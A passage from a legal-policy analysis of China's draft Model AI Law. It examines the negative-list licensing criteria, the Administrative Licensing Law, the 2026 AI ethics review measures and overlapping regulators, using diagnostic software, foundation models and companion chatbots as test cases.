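Both criteria come nearly word for word from Article 21 of the Data Security Law, which has been in force since September 2021. The Model AI Law refers to attacks where Article 21 refers to data leaks, and it adds economic order to the interests that could be harmed.

This wording does not obviously cover harm from an AI system that is working as designed. "Illegal use" could be read broadly to include a provider running a biased system in breach of the draft's own duty to prevent bias. But almost any harmful AI would then qualify, so the criterion would no longer separate the dangerous products from the rest. Even this broad reading would not cover a harmful design that broke no rule.

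The formula also measures how bad the harm could be but not how likely it is. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, propose a fuller set of factors for a Chinese AI law: the size of the audience, the maturity of the technology, the probability of accidents, how far the damage would spread, which interests it would affect, and how seriously it would affect them. They want regulators to apply these factors to each use of a system, because the same system can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Their article is about the EU's AI Act and Chinese law in general, not the Model AI Law, but their factors would cover accidents that Article 23 seems to miss.

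In addition to its formula, the Data Security Law requires regions and government departments to compile catalogs of important data. The catalogs came slowly, and companies that wanted to send data abroad often had to guess whether theirs was "important". In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration stopped requiring companies to declare data as important for export reviews unless an authority had told them or publicly announced that it was. The negative list would have this safeguard from the start, since a product that isn't listed needs no license. This is a good reply to Shi, provided that the entries themselves are clear.

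### Three systems

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumors in lung scans. Someone who tampered with it could make it miss cancers in hundreds of hospitals, so the software could meet the harm criterion. But the authority could also reasonably decide that doctors would catch most errors and that no single tool is very important. Article 23 provides no way to choose between these views. It also leaves open whether an entry on the negative list would cover all diagnostic software or only software that works without a doctor.

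The company's diagnostic software would normally also need registration as a medical device. Since August 2026, China has had ethical guidelines for research on AI medical imaging, which cover algorithm development, trials and clinical use, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026). Version 1.0 has no rule on whether the AI authority would accept a medical regulator's findings or examine the same software again.

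The harm a general-purpose model could cause depends on abilities and uses that may become clear only after training. Article 43 gives developers of foundation models special duties without mentioning the negative list. This suggests that the drafters didn't expect every foundation model to be on it, but no article indicates which ones would be.

An entry could avoid the problem by using a quantity the developer knows in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a developer can estimate that number from the planned training run. The measure is crude because better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing, so the authority would have to revise the threshold often. Article 23 allows an entry of this kind but doesn't require one.

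The criteria fit companion chatbots worst. Such a chatbot matters little to the economy, but an attacker could steal its users' intimate conversations, which would count as harm from illegal access. One of the main dangers, however, is that users come to depend emotionally on a service that is working as intended. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, trace this risk to the strong emotional bond these services create. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names emotional dependence and algorithmic discrimination as increasingly prominent risks. The authority could therefore list the chatbot because of the possible theft, but the risk of dependence would not count toward the decision.

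Dong and Wang find that even China's dedicated rules on humanlike AI need better definitions of their central concepts and leave the position of the regulated companies unclear. They recommend a general definition followed by examples, and separate duties for companies that supply such services directly and those that supply them indirectly. Combining a definition with examples would also suit the negative list. An entry for diagnostic software, for instance, could define the class in one sentence and then name a few products that it covers and a few that it doesn't.

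### Does an open list satisfy the licensing law?

Chapter 2 of China's Administrative Licensing Law limits what the state may license as well as who may create a license. Article 12 allows licenses for activities that directly affect national security, public safety, or people's health, lives and property, among other things. Article 13 lets the state do without a license where competition, industry bodies or later supervision can deal with the problem. The lung-scan software could qualify for licensing under Article 12 and still not need a second license if the medical regulator's checks were good enough.

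Article 18 requires the creator of a license to specify the authority that grants it, the conditions, the procedure and the time limits. Version 1.0 specifies all four, but the scope of its license is open to doubt. Article 16 lets lower-ranking rules fill in the details of a license that a statute has created, but forbids them to create new licenses. The drafters could argue that the Model AI Law creates a single license and that each entry on the negative list only identifies where it applies. A company could answer that the criteria are so broad that the decision to require a license is really made when an entry is added to the list.

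The drafters would probably win this argument, because other Chinese statutes already work in a similar way. The Special Equipment Safety Law, in force since 2014, subjects boilers, elevators and other dangerous machinery to special controls and leaves the detailed catalog to a regulator. But the statute itself names the types of machinery, and the State Council must approve the catalog. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law has neither safeguard. Adding both would give the law a firmer legal basis and answer much of Jason Zhou's objection to how the list would be created, though it would also make updates slower.

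The authority can revise a list without going back to the legislature, so it can respond quickly to changes in the technology. An article published by Fudan University warns that a hurried AI law may fail to keep pace with the technology. Xu and Zhang Limei similarly criticize the EU's risk classes as too static. They would treat self-driving systems as high-risk at first and move them to a lower class as the technology and the roads improve. A gradual approach like this has a precedent in China, where, according to Wang and colleagues, regulation of self-driving cars has already moved from local pilots to national standards.

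Products could likewise leave a negative list as they became safer, but companies would have less reason to welcome quick additions. The promised six months' notice covers only the first list, and an answer under Article 32 would not bind the authority that gave it. A fixed notice period for additions, with an exception for emergencies, would remove much of the uncertainty and still let the list change almost as quickly.

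### A list that Chinese regulators have written

The general rules on ethics reviews were still unfinished when Jason Zhou asked how the negative list would relate to those reviews. The ministries adopted the rules on 7 September 2023, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). In April 2026, ten departments released a version for AI, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026). Under these measures, an ethics committee inside the institution, or an outside service center, reviews AI research and development that may raise ethical risks. For some activities, a group of experts organized by the government must then check the committee's opinion.

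The two lead ministries, for industry and for science and technology, work with other departments to publish a list of those activities and adjust it as needed. The list has three entries, which the industry ministry sets out in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026).

| Development work that needs expert re-review | Test system it might cover | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behavior, emotions and health | Companion chatbot | Whether conversation alone counts as "integration" (人机融合) |
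| Models, applications and systems able to mobilize the public or guide social consciousness | General-purpose model | How to judge this ability before training |
| Highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health | Diagnosis tool | How much a doctor must do before the tool is no longer "highly autonomous" |

Unlike Article 23, these entries cover systems that cause harm without an attacker, which is an important improvement. The first concerns effects on the user's mind and health, and the third concerns the danger of the setting. But the entries describe broad kinds of work without thresholds or examples, and words such as "strongly" give reviewers a lot of discretion.

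The ministries have also been slow to revise the three kinds of activity on their list. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* (2026) describes the same three in the earlier draft, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) traces them to the general rules of 2023. Yet companion chatbots and AI agents spread widely in the meantime. Regulators may therefore leave a list unchanged even when they have the power to adjust it quickly.

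Vague entries do less damage in the ethics list than they would in a licensing regime. A researcher who is unsure can start with the institution's own committee, which also makes the final decision after considering the experts' opinion. Under the Model AI Law, a company that guessed wrong could be fined up to 4% of its revenue. The ethics list shows that Chinese regulators can agree on a short, public list of risky AI work, but the negative list would need more exact entries.

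Under this procedure, which Geopolitechs calls "quasi-administrative approval", an applicant submits a risk assessment, an emergency plan, and a research plan with the proposed algorithms, data sources, test methods and expected users. A developer can prepare all of this before training, unlike the logs that version 1.0 requires from license applicants. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and the experts have another 30 to give their opinion. The total of 60 days is slightly longer than the 55-day maximum for a license, so some Chinese developers already face a comparable wait.

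Version 1.0 still does not link this process to a license, though it requires license applicants to have an ethics review system and to carry out reviews under national rules. The authority might count a favorable expert opinion toward the license, or it might start over. According to Zhou and colleagues, version 3.0 extends ethics review over the whole life of an AI system, which may answer part of Jason Zhou's objection.

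### One authority and overlapping rules

The drafters hoped to avoid duplicate procedures by putting a single authority in charge of regulating AI. Shi doubted this would be enough, because China had tried something similar with privacy. The Personal Information Protection Law put the Cyberspace Administration in charge of coordination, but the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others kept their own powers. Shi concluded that a new AI office would need clear powers to investigate and enforce, and that the law would have to limit the authority of existing agencies.

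Version 1.0 gives the office such powers but does not limit those of other departments. Article 12 only requires them to cooperate. Qiheng Chen thought the boundary between the office's powers and theirs would be hard to draw, because existing regulators already deal with competition, privacy and the industries that use AI. The drafters would have to identify harms from AI that existing laws can't address, in Chen's view. The criteria in Article 23 don't help identify them, since older laws already punish many attacks and much illegal use.

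Xu and Zhang Limei also want a national AI authority. They argue that agencies with overlapping powers write duplicate rules to expand their jurisdiction and pass difficult problems to one another. But the authority they propose would coordinate, and each industry's regulators would write the detailed rules. That division suits the lung-scan software better than a single office would, because medical regulators know more about how a diagnosis can go wrong.

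Hunter Dorwart expected filings to overlap, but thought companies could fit some of the draft's other duties, such as keeping training logs and assessing impacts, into their existing compliance programs. Dividing liability in contracts would be harder, because the draft and the privacy law assign roles to companies differently.

The overlap has grown since then. According to Han Kun, within a few weeks in early 2026 five departments issued the rules on humanlike AI, ten issued the ethics measures, the industry ministry published a standards system for humanoid robots, and the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules on digital humans. A companion chatbot with an animated face could fall under three of the four. Han Kun's lawyers see all four as layers of one framework, with ethics review as the base, but a company would still have to work out which layers applied to it.

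Article 26 of the ethics measures contains a partial remedy. Developers may skip the expert re-review if their work is already subject to registration, filing or approval, for example under the rules on generative AI, and if that procedure checks compliance with ethical requirements. The industry ministry presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. A similar clause in the Model AI Law could spare the lung-scan company a second examination of the same risks, even if every ministry kept its present powers.
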